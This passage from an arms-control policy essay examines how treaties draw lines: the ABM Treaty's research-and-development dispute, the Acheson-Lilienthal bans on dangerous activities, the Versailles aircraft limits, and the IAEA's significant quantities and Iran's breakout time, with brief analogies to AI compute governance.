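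Sofaer's argument is weakest in its use of Statement D, which refers to the future devices as "ABM systems", the same term that Article V uses. If the term covered only the technology of 1972, an ABM system based on other physical principles would be a contradiction. Sofaer also needed the term to change its meaning from one article to the next. The administration accepted that the treaty restrained the deployment of space lasers, but the ban on deployment is in Article III, which also applies to "ABM systems". Statement D contains no ban and only sets out how the parties would agree on limits. If the term includes lasers, Article V forbids testing them in space, and if it does not, hardly anything in the treaty stops a state from deploying them. In 1987 Sofaer wrote that the parties had believed Articles I, II and III together barred deployment of such devices, which concedes most of the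 case against his reading.

### The replies

Raymond Garthoff had negotiated the disputed definition. In December 1971 a Soviet delegate suggested linking its two halves with a phrase such as "consisting of". Garthoff reminded the Soviets that there could be future systems and proposed "currently consisting of" instead. The Soviet delegates accepted this the next day and told him that some of their colleagues had strongly objected. Garthoff's *Policy versus the law* presented the reinterpretation as a conflict between what the administration wanted and what the law allowed. He was defending his own drafting, and the negotiating record consists largely of American cables and notes rather than an agreed transcript. But every senior American negotiator except Nitze agreed with him, and Nitze had publicly supported the traditional reading as late as May 1985.

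Abram Chayes, a former State Department legal adviser, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under-secretary of the Air Force, answered Sofaer in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1986. They argued that Article II defines a system by its function and names the components of 1972 only as examples. The Department of State (1972) had similarly written, when it submitted the treaty to President Nixon, that the article defines an ABM system "in terms of its function".

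Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, examined what the Nixon administration had told senators before they approved the treaty. In March 1987 he said he had "not identified a single statement" in that record that explicitly supported the broad reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. He found several against it. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, had told senators in writing that the treaty allowed countries to develop lasers for fixed, land-based systems but not to develop ABM systems in space. Senator James Buckley, one of only two senators to vote against the treaty, had read Article V the same way and objected that it would prevent the testing of a laser in orbit.

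Soviet practice supported the narrow reading. In June 1985, four months before McFarlane's announcement, the chief of the Soviet general staff wrote in *Pravda* that the ban on space-based systems covered the lasers and beam weapons of SDI. Supporters of the broad reading cited a 1972 statement by the Soviet defence minister that the treaty did not limit "research and experimental work" on missile defence. However, he had not mentioned lasers or space, and his statement was true of fixed systems under either reading.

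Neither side in this dispute objected much to Smith's line between research and development. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, which supported the broad reading, also states that "development begins when testing begins". The two sides disagreed about which systems the ban covered, which a clear line between stages could not settle.

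### What the broad reading would have freed

Sofaer's broad reading would have allowed the United States to test lasers and particle beams in space without limit, as long as it did not deploy them. Its supporters thought SDI could not succeed without it. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a statement in the Congressional Record of May 1987, said that the traditional reading would make SDI "merely an endless, wasteful research program". The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* acknowledged that a vigorous research programme had gone ahead under the traditional reading, but said that some important projects needed long planning that could begin only under the broad reading.

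The immediate gain would have been small. The first defences that SDI's managers hoped to deploy relied on rockets in orbit that would collide with Soviet missiles, and even Nitze thought these were ordinary interceptor missiles, which Article V banned on either reading. Lasers powerful enough to be useful were many years away. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who studied the test plans under a government contract, concluded that the programme could address all its outstanding scientific questions within the traditional reading.

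The administration never used its new reading. Within days of the announcement, Secretary of State George Shultz called it "fully justified" but said that tests would keep to the traditional, restrictive reading. Antonia Chayes (1987), in *Constitutional drama. Washington's wrangle over the meaning of the ABM Treaty*, noted that Congress could deal with the matter through its control of spending. In late 1987 Congress barred money for tests that went beyond the traditional reading, and it renewed the restriction in the following years. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993.

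Even under that reading, officials found ways to test close to the treaty's limits. The treaty restricted "components" and tests "in an ABM mode", so the Defense Department could argue that a device was only an adjunct, or that its target did not behave like a strategic missile. One planned experiment, Zenith Star, which never flew, would have used a large laser in space to attack accelerating rockets. The department judged in 1988 that this would comply, partly because the targets would accelerate downward, whereas a missile accelerates upward after launch. Brent Scowcroft, who became national security adviser in 1989, proposed a better check, asking whether the United States would object if it saw the Soviets run the same test.

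### The test limits of 1997

After the Cold War the argument moved to theatre missile defences, which protect troops and cities from shorter-range missiles. The treaty allowed these, but Article VI forbade the parties to give them the ability to stop strategic missiles or to test them in an ABM mode. An interceptor built to stop shorter-range missiles may also have some ability to stop strategic ones. Russia feared that the United States would direct its new theatre systems against Russian strategic missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*.

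The governments tried to settle the matter by limiting tests. Under the *First Agreed Statement of September 26, 1997, Relating to the ABM Treaty* (1997), a theatre system complied with the treaty if its interceptor had never exceeded 3 kilometres per second and its test targets stayed within 5 kilometres per second and a range of 3,500 kilometres. Warheads from intercontinental missiles re-enter the atmosphere at about 7 kilometres per second, much faster than the permitted targets. A second statement applied the same target limits to systems with faster interceptors. It also banned space-based interceptors for theatre defence, as Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin had agreed in a joint statement that March, printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997).

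These numbers were easier to apply than "in an ABM mode", because each side could track the other's flight tests. But keeping to the target limits did not settle whether the faster systems, which worried Russia most, were lawful. The Congressional Research Service notes that each country still had to determine that for itself. A limit on tests also does not directly limit what a system can do. An interceptor tested only against slow targets may still hit a faster one, and its engineers can estimate the odds without a flight test that others would see.

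The agreements never took effect. When the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed them, the Acronym Institute recorded that each signatory still had to ratify or approve them. The Clinton administration at first planned to do without the Senate's consent. Spring (1997), in *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run on the ABM*, attacked this plan as an attempt to alter the treaty while bypassing the Senate. The administration later promised to submit the agreements but never did, since many Republican senators wanted to get rid of the treaty altogether. Russia approved the agreements in 2000. President George W. Bush then withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, effective 13 June 2002.

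### When the laboratory is enough

Missile defence suits a stage test unusually well. No general would trust an untested system to stop nuclear warheads, so a programme eventually had to move from the laboratory to flight tests, which satellites could watch. A nationwide defence was still years away after a successful test, so the other side had time to respond. Scientists in both countries could explore new ideas without committing a breach. In March 1985 the Soviet Union proposed banning research on "space-strike arms" as well, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, but the two governments never agreed to a ban and, judging by Sary Shagan, might have policed one badly.

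Other technologies can become dangerous before they reach a visible test. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991, without a confirmed nuclear explosion. A treaty that applied only from the first explosive test would not have covered that programme. In biology the danger can arise even earlier, when research itself creates a dangerous strain.

Simulation can replace visible tests that engineers once needed. Nuclear-armed states that have stopped explosive testing now maintain their warheads partly with computer models and sub-critical experiments, which is a good reason for the Monitor to count both as development. But satellite images cannot show whether a computer is running a warhead model or a weather forecast. If drafters move the line back to cover such work, they lose the main advantage of Smith's line, and other states have to inspect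 the laboratory or prove what the work was for.

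## Judging by inherent danger: activities banned whatever their purpose

If a treaty bans an activity outright, other states have to prove only that it took place, not its purpose. Governments have seldom gone that far. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes interwar proposals to put air power under international control as one of the few broad campaigns to limit a technology because people thought it dangerous in itself. Winston Churchill supported the proposals. In 1946 David Lilienthal's board of consultants worked out the first full theory of such a ban, for atomic energy.

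### Why the board gave up on inspection

The board first tried to make a ban on atomic bombs work through international inspection. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), explains why the board unanimously abandoned the attempt.

Part of the trouble was practical. Because so much of the work was dual-use, inspectors would have to look for small departures from lawful operations. A single large enrichment plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors to track scientists, and probably students, as well as meters and accounts. The board doubted that capable people would take such dreary jobs. It also expected inspectors who did no research to fall behind, and they could not search for a plant whose working principle they did not know.

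The board worried more about rivalry. If every country ran its own atomic industry, each would suspect its neighbours of cheating, and that suspicion would be a strong reason to start a secret programme.

### Safe and dangerous work

Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three major problems of making a bomb, either as it stood or after "subtle alterations".

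| Problem in making a bomb | Only the Authority could | States and companies could |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Prospect for, mine and refine uranium and thorium | Buy supplies for ordinary commercial uses |
| Fissile material | Enrich uranium, make plutonium and extract it | Run research reactors and some power reactors on material that is hard to use in bombs |
| The weapon itself | Research and develop atomic explosives | Do any other research |

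An activity could count as dangerous without being enough to make a bomb. Uranium mining did, although a mine's owner would still need plants and a weapons laboratory. An activity was safe if, under light supervision, it could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators wanted.

The criterion resembles the reading of "materially advance" based on causal contribution, but it applies to whole kinds of activity rather than to each step. A state could not defend a mine by showing that it had shortened the path to a weapon by only a week. The board did exempt quantities that were small compared with what a weapon needs, so the criterion still involved a question of degree.

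Banning an activity whatever its purpose makes violations much easier to prove. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that if only the Authority could mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else would be a "red light", with no need to wait for evidence of misuse. Similarly, if enrichment were banned, a state would be in breach as soon as it began to build an enrichment plant, even if it had a finished reactor next door that could use the fuel.

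The board wanted the dangerous work, including research on explosives, to continue under the Authority because it thought that ignorance of what such weapons could become was also a danger. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. A government might still seize any on its soil, but everyone would then know what it was doing.

### Denatured fuel

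The board hoped to leave about half of any future nuclear power industry in national hands. This depended on "denaturing" uranium-235 or plutonium, which meant mixing it with another isotope of the same element so that it would still work as reactor fuel but would be hard to use in a bomb. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a government that seized the denatured fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it.

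The public took this for a stronger promise than it was. On 9 April 1946 the State Department released a correction by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, two of whom, Robert Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had sat on the board. In their statement, reproduced with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they said that a country would probably need one to three years to build a plant to remove the added isotope and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it already had the plant, it might need only months. They thought it unwise to count on even a year without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed, and added that in some cases denaturing would only weaken the bomb. They still expected denaturing to be useful as part of the larger scheme.

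Denatured fuel was therefore safe only while nobody had an enrichment plant, so the list of safe activities depended on strict enforcement of the list of dangerous ones. The board wrote that the boundary between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed" and gave denaturing as an example of why the Authority would have to keep reviewing it.

The idea still partly holds for uranium, since ordinary reactor fuel is uranium-235 heavily diluted with another isotope. It holds less well for plutonium, nearly all of which the IAEA now treats as material a state could use in a bomb, whatever its mix of isotopes.

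### The Baruch Plan

The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept international control of the dangerous activities but added punishment for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

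The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with the weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first. It feared the plan would preserve the American monopoly, and in December 1946 it declined to endorse the plan. The Commission gave up in 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test.

Baruch's additions made agreement harder, but the original proposal had the same weakness over timing. In the letter that accompanied the report by Barnard and colleagues, Dean Acheson's committee wrote that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs by any particular date. The committee also worried about disclosure, estimating that the information other governments needed just to discuss the plan might save a capable country as much as one year out of five.

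*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that radical schemes of this kind can attract wide support that proves tenuous and cynical. The governments never got as far as testing the line between safe and dangerous work, so the failure is weak evidence against the line. It is better evidence that a country with a dangerous technology and a country without it will quarrel over who gives up what first.

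### Korea, 1992

Later texts kept the ban on dangerous activities but dropped the international body that was to carry them out. North and South Korea signed a joint declaration on 20 January 1992, and it entered into force a month later, according to NTI's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization*. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text, *Joint Declaration on The Denuclearization of The Korean Peninsula* (2008), bans nuclear weapons and also forbids either side to "possess nuclear reprocessing and uranium enrichment facilities", with no exception for reactor fuel.

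Inspection was the weak point of the *Joint Declaration of the Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula*. Under Article 4, each side could inspect only sites that it had selected and the other side had agreed to, and a joint commission had to settle the procedures. The commission never settled them, and no inspections under the declaration took place. North Korea already had a reprocessing plant, which it called a radiochemical laboratory. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, showed American visitors an enrichment plant in 2010 and pronounced the declaration void in 2013.

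South Korea built neither kind of plant, though its scientists enriched a tiny amount of uranium in experiments that became public in 2004. It is unclear whether those experiments broke the declaration, which bans "facilities" but does not mention research. South Korea's restraint may not last, because President Trump dropped long-standing American opposition to South Korean enrichment in November 2025, and the Arms Control Association (2026) reports that the two governments are negotiating the scope of a programme.

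### Iraq, 1991

The UN Security Council imposed a much wider ban on Iraq after the Gulf War. *Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to agree not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, material usable in them, "any subsystems or components", or any related "research, development, support or manufacturing facilities". Iraq had fifteen days to declare everything it had in these categories. The IAEA would take custody of the weapons-usable material, and inspectors would destroy or remove the rest. The embargo on Iraqi exports would stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

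The ban applied regardless of purpose. The IAEA shipped Iraq's highly enriched research-reactor fuel out of the country even though the fuel had been lawful under the NPT. But the word "related" still left room for argument about which laboratories the ban covered. The Council removed most of that ambiguity in August 1991, after Iraq had hidden parts of its programme. Resolution 707 required Iraq to halt "all nuclear activities of any kind" except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry, according to a summary by the United Nations.

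This worked as disarmament. Inspectors found and dismantled an enrichment programme that routine IAEA inspections had missed. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and reported finding no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it.

The ban on Iraq's nuclear activities did not reassure the United States and Britain, which invaded in 2003, partly on the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The board had expected an outright ban to produce clear danger signals. A forbidden mine or plant would be such a signal, but governments that already distrust a country may take the absence of one as proof of good concealment. The Security Council lifted the nuclear restrictions in December 2010. Few drafters could copy them, since Iraq accepted them as a defeated state under embargo.

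### The United Arab Emirates and the "Gold Standard"

The United Arab Emirates gave up the same activities in exchange for American nuclear trade. Article 7 of the two countries' agreement, published in the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), bars the UAE from possessing enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory and from engaging there in activities "for, or relating to" enrichment or reprocessing. The agreement entered into force on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. No earlier American partner had accepted such an obligation in a nuclear cooperation agreement. Taiwan accepted a similar one in an agreement that took effect in 2014.

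The phrase "relating to" covers a good deal of preparation, whether or not it is material. Materiality matters only for the remedy. If the UAE "materially violates" Article 7, the United States may stop cooperating, demand its equipment back and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Before acting, it must consider whether the violation was deliberate. If it was not, and the UAE can correct it, the United States should try to give it the chance. If the UAE left the agreement, the ban would continue for as long as American-supplied material or equipment covered by the agreement remained in the country.

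In 2009, the Arms Control Association reported critics' objection that the restriction did not apply to other suppliers, such as France. The agreement does not require France to refuse to sell the UAE enrichment equipment, but the UAE may not enrich uranium with equipment from any supplier.

American officials came to call this arrangement the Gold Standard, and many in Congress wanted it for Saudi Arabia. The agreement the two governments signed in July 2026 does not follow it. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, says the parties may approve enrichment in the kingdom, possibly with American technology, after a two-year joint study. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

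Press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and operate, keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. The idea partly resembles Lilienthal's Authority, except that one foreign government would run the plant rather than an international body. It has the same weakness, since Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations broke down, which would warn other states but leave Saudi Arabia with the centrifuges.

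On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 49 to block a resolution against the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Senator Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had said a year earlier that any Saudi agreement should meet the Gold Standard. In the debate he defended this one, saying "We want them to do this with us", and opponents of the resolution warned that Riyadh would turn to China if the agreement were blocked. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published five days before the vote, predicted that the agreement would enter into force later in December.

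The UAE may now ask for the same terms. In 2009 the United States confirmed that it would treat the UAE no less favourably than any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East.

### The need for a bottleneck

A ban on a dangerous activity prevents the weapon only if every route to the weapon passes through that activity. Nuclear weapons meet this condition because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Barnard and colleagues on Lilienthal's board remarked that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They expected no discovery to end the dependence on uranium, and so far none has.

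A country that gave up only enrichment or only reprocessing would still have a route to weapons material, so the Korean and Emirati texts ban both. Together, the two activities form a bottleneck, and drafters of AI treaties hope that computing chips will be a similar one.

A bottleneck can also become harder to detect while remaining unavoidable. The Arms Control Association points out that enrichment no longer needs plants on the scale of Oak Ridge and that a state can hide centrifuges in small or underground sites. The choice of method can also make enrichment harder to detect. The board listed enrichment "by any methods now known to us", and in the 1980s Iraq built much of its programme around a method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned, so foreign intelligence agencies were not looking for it. A ban on enrichment by any means covers both old and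 new techniques, but other states still have to find the plant. If they must search widely for hidden sites, they lose much of the advantage the board hoped to gain by ignoring purpose.

### Who bears the cost

Because the test ignores purpose, it restricts a country that only wants electricity as much as one that wants a bomb. In practice it restricts the peaceful country more, since a government determined to build a weapon may cheat. Many states that gave up enrichment would never have gone on to build weapons.

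The objection is stronger because a ban burdens countries unevenly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a think tank's count of fourteen countries that enrich uranium. Nine of them have nuclear weapons, and the other five enrich without having them, as the NPT's right to peaceful nuclear energy allows. A country that accepts a ban must buy its fuel abroad, perhaps from one of those fourteen, and trust the seller not to use the supply as leverage.

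Defenders of the bans reply that a country can have nuclear power without making the fuel. UAE USA United's *UAE-US Partnership for Secure Nuclear Energy*, which promotes the partnership, says reactors provide 25 per cent of the UAE's electricity. The UAE chose its ban and received something in return. The agreement states that the country's inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy is unaffected. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails.

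This answers the complaint about electricity fairly well. It is less convincing on dependence, because the United States promised only to "endeavor" to ensure the UAE a reliable supply, and it barely addresses the complaint about unequal treatment. Lilienthal's board had a better answer to the complaint about unequal treatment, since its plan would eventually have taken dangerous work away from every government, including the American one. The unfairness comes from applying the test to only some countries, as governments have done ever since.

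Iran has long refused restrictions that other states without nuclear weapons do not face. Trump has suggested that he wants Iran to suspend enrichment for fifteen to twenty years. The Arms Control Association expects this suspension to be harder to negotiate if Saudi Arabia might have enrichment technology on its soil after two years.

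## Judging by number: capability thresholds and breakout time

A state that gives up enrichment loses its own supply of reactor fuel as well as a route to the bomb. A numerical limit is less drastic because it bans an activity only above a measured level. An inspector who finds uranium above that level can report a breach without asking what the uranium was for, and a government that stays below it knows it is complying.

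Numerical limits have two drawbacks. A state can go right up to the limit, and a limit chosen for one generation of technology may be far too loose or too tight for the next. The second problem arose after the First World War, when the Allies tried to separate Germany's civil aircraft from military ones by measuring them.

### The nine rules for German aircraft

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having a military or naval air force but let it fly civil aircraft. In January 1919, while the Allies were drafting the treaty, a committee of their air experts advised that no rule could separate civil from military aviation. The experts thought civil aircraft were so easy to convert to military use that any measure strict enough to prevent conversion would also hold back civil aviation.

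The Allied leaders rejected this advice. During 1919 and 1920 their inspectors kept confiscating aircraft that the Germans called civil, and in the autumn of 1920 the leaders told the experts to write rules. The experts replied that this was impossible, but the leaders insisted. P. R. C. Groves, a retired British brigadier-general, describes these events in a memorandum on civil and military aviation that the League of Nations (1930) published in its *Enquiries* into international air navigation.

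Germany accepted the resulting nine rules in May 1922. An aeroplane counted as military if it could climb to 4,000 metres, fly at 170 kilometres an hour or carry more than 600 kilogrammes, according to Papers Past's *German Air Traffic*, a newspaper report from that July. The rules also banned single-seaters with engines of more than 60 horsepower, according to Wonders of World Aviation, along with pilotless aircraft. They capped fuel and airship volume. Germany had to declare its aircraft factories and register its aircraft and pilots, and an Allied committee supervised compliance with the rules.

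Vocke (1981) writes in *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* that the limits kept new German designs well below the standard of foreign civil aircraft for years. Owners had to destroy aircraft that exceeded the limits, even if they already had a German registration. In 1921, Allied inspectors had destroyed some aircraft for supposedly breaching definitions that the Allies had not yet published.

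Much of the industry evaded the rules. German firms opened branch factories abroad, and by 1925 aircraft that exceeded the limits were flying in Germany with Swedish, Swiss or Italian registrations. The French air minister had admitted in 1922 that German construction in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Spain was a delicate point.

The rules also became outdated quickly. The Allies were supposed to review them every two years, and in March 1924 Germany asked for changes because aviation had progressed. The Allies answered in June 1925. Hansard's *German Aviation Restrictions* (1925) records that they raised the speed limit from 170 to 180 kilometres an hour and the load limit from 600 to 900 kilogrammes, including crew and instruments, a modest change after three years of rapid development. By 1930 Groves could cite a British airliner on the route from Cairo to Karachi that the 1922 rules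 would have classed as a warplane because its ceiling was 17,000 feet, about 5,200 metres.

Groves says the Allies dropped the rules because they came to see them as unfair, since most of their own civil aircraft would have counted as military. Better relations with Germany after the Locarno treaties of 1925 also contributed. An agreement of May 1926 abolished the technical limits but kept the ban on military aviation. Under the new restrictions, no more than 36 members of the armed forces could hold pilot's licences over six years, according to the U.S. State Department's *Air clauses*, and Germany had to keep lists of factories, engines and pilots for the League of Nations. German commercial aviation then grew rapidly, and in March 1935 the Nazi government announced that it had an air force.

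Groves accepted that the nine rules had prevented the development of military aviation while they lasted, but complained that they had done so by holding back civil aviation too, as the experts had predicted. He thought the problem was worst for large aircraft, because airlines and bomber crews both want range, speed and carrying capacity. Small military and civil aircraft had become easier to tell apart. By 1930 a fighter often had a 500-horsepower engine and a light civil aeroplane one of 40 to 100 horsepower. A limit of 200 would have separated them, whereas the old limit of 60 would have banned many harmless aircraft. A numerical limit works best when permitted and prohibited uses need clearly different amounts of the quantity being limited.

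### The significant quantity

Uranium appears to meet that condition, because there is plenty of room for a line between power-plant fuel and weapons-grade uranium. The fuel usually contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium at least 90 per cent, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

The number that inspectors use most is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive device. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing and are not limits on what a state may have.

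The agency uses the significant quantity to set inspection goals. Inspectors at a plant should be able to conclude that nobody has diverted that much material over an accounting period. How often they visit depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts, which the agency puts at days or weeks for highly enriched uranium and three to twelve months for less enriched uranium. The agency also maps the routes by which a state could obtain bomb material, without judging whether the state intends to follow any of them.

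A state has no right to divert smaller amounts. Secretly taking seven kilograms of plutonium for a weapon would break its obligations just as taking eight would, though inspectors would be less likely to notice.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, says it is incorrect to describe the significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb, as people often do. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, Moore estimates, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The IAEA's choice of figure is therefore partly a budget decision. Moore thinks that if a state could divert enough material for a weapon while staying below the significant quantity, governments should at least recognise the gap and keep reviewing the risk.

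A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, but 75 kilograms in uranium enriched to less than that. Before the restrictions of the 2010s, Iran had 196 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent, according to the Washington Institute. That stock contained at most 39 kilograms of uranium-235, or about half a significant quantity by the agency's count. Yet it was nearly enough for a bomb if Iran enriched it further, and Iran had already done most of the enrichment work needed.

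### How the 2015 deal set its limits

Breakout time is the time a state would need to reach the prohibited outcome once it stopped complying. In the debate over Iran, the term usually refers only to the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, which analysts generally take to be one significant quantity.

The governments that negotiated the 2015 deal with Iran wanted a breakout time of about a year, so that they would have time to respond if Iran broke its commitments. In effect, they adopted the remaining-distance reading of "materially advance", with twelve months as the threshold. But inspectors cannot measure breakout time, because it depends on future events, so the negotiators limited three things that inspectors could measure.

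| | Before the limits | Under the 2015 deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to about 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stockpile | More than 7,000 kg at 3.67 per cent, plus 196 kg at 19.75 per cent | 300 kg at 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | More than 10,000 | 5,060 | 10 years |
| Resulting breakout time | 2 to 3 months | About 12 months | The first decade |

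Most of these figures come from the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). The deal also restricted the plutonium route by requiring Iran to redesign an unfinished reactor and forgo reprocessing for 15 years.

A cap on the enrichment level would not have been enough by itself, because most of the effort comes early. About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, and a plant enriches the uranium by removing the others. The table below assumes, for simplicity, that the plant loses no uranium-235.

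| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms left of the original 1,000 | Progress toward 90 per cent, in atoms removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 per cent (natural) | 1,000 | None |
| 3.67 per cent (the deal's cap) | 191 | 82 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 35 | 97 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 12 | More than 99 per cent |
| 90 per cent (weapons-grade) | 8 | Complete |

Counting atoms overstates the progress somewhat, because the work a centrifuge does is not exactly proportional to the atoms it removes. The Arms Control Association estimates that enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons-grade. But by either measure, a state is more than halfway to weapons-grade before it passes reactor grade. Uranium at 3.67 per cent is therefore much closer to 90 per cent in time than it looks.

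The size of a uranium stockpile matters as much as its enrichment level. The physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser called low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work" (quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock*, 2015). A state needs roughly 1,000 kilograms of it to make one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium. With only 300 kilograms, Iran would also have had to enrich some natural uranium.

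The limits on stockpile and centrifuges also depend on each other, because if the deal had capped only one, Iran could have made up for it with more of the other. In *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, the Bipartisan Policy Center calculated that a state with about 1,800 kilograms of low-enriched uranium would need roughly 30,000 of Iran's first-generation centrifuges, known as IR-1s, to break out within four weeks. For a state with 300 kilograms, it used a figure of 65,000.

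Limiting the number of centrifuges caps enrichment capacity only if they are all alike. Newer models can do several times the work of an IR-1, so the deal restricted them separately. It let Iran deploy some of them in years 11 to 13, but within limits meant to keep the country's total enrichment capacity constant. After that the restrictions loosened. Critics complained that the deal secured only twelve months of breakout time, and for only ten years.

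### Breakout estimates after 2018

The United States left the deal in May 2018, but Iran kept to the limits for another year. In January 2019 the US director of national intelligence still put the breakout time at about twelve months. Iran began to exceed the limits in stages in May 2019 and notified the IAEA before each step.

By June 2020 Iran had 1,088 kilograms of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 per cent, and was running more than 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges and several hundred advanced ones. The Arms Control Association reported breakout estimates of three to six months. The estimates varied partly because outsiders knew much less about how the advanced machines performed than about the IR-1. If a treaty had banned breakout times of less than five months, it would have been unclear whether Iran was in breach, but its stockpile was clearly over the 300-kilogram limit.

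In April 2021 Iran began stockpiling uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which takes over 90 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons-grade, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said Iran was probably one or two weeks from being able to produce enough material for a weapon.

The IAEA last estimated Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at about 440 kilograms, as of the day Israel attacked in June 2025. This contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is roughly where the estimate of ten weapons comes from. Inspectors have not verified the stockpile since, so the figure gives an upper bound on what Iran had at declared sites then but does not show how much it can use now.

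The present breakout time is even harder to estimate because it also depends on how many working centrifuges Iran has and where they are. Unlike a purpose test, numerical limits don't fail when a government hides its motives. But they depend on inspectors having access, so other governments can learn little from them once the inspectors have left.

Restoring the 2015 limits would not restore the one-year breakout time, because Iran now has better centrifuges. *Coming Up Short*, by the anonymous analyst strategicsimplicity, estimates that even a deal that eliminated all of Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium would produce a breakout time of only six or seven months. This estimate pessimistically assumes that Iran has replacement centrifuges on hand, but a fixed limit does constrain less as technology improves. The same applies to limits on the computation used to train AI, because better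 algorithms achieve more with the same amount of computation.

### What breakout time leaves out

A state with enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb still has to build the device, a step called weaponisation, and in most plans fit it to a missile. Former US officials have said weaponisation could take Iran about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 gave six months for the material but about two years for a bomb. A government that mistakes the time needed for the material for the time needed for a bomb will think it has much less time than it does, and may attack when it could still negotiate.

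The usual estimate also assumes that Iran would stop at one bomb. The Arms Control Association considers this highly improbable, since a single untested weapon is a poor deterrent. A government that wanted several would need more material and would risk detection for longer.

Defenders of the measure can answer that making the material is the hardest step and the easiest to count. Weaponisation is easier to hide and its progress is difficult to quantify, so a treaty that relied on detecting it would rely on the weakest evidence. Leaving weaponisation out also makes the estimate cautious, which is reasonable for negotiators setting a limit but less so for a government deciding whether to use force.

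Breakout time measures what a state could do, whatever it intends. Iran's fell by at least half between 2019 and 2020, while the State Department assessed that Iran was not doing the main work of developing a weapon. Every country has a breakout time, and Japan's is probably short too. Governments insisted on a breakout time of a year for Iran because they already distrusted it, so their judgement about a state's purpose decided whether it had to accept numerical limits.

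Secret sites are a more serious objection. The usual calculation covers plants that inspectors know about, so the real breakout time could be shorter than the estimate. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* warned that Iran could build a hidden centrifuge plant, as it had done before. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, US intelligence agencies also thought Iran would be more likely to use secret facilities than declared ones if it decided to make a bomb.

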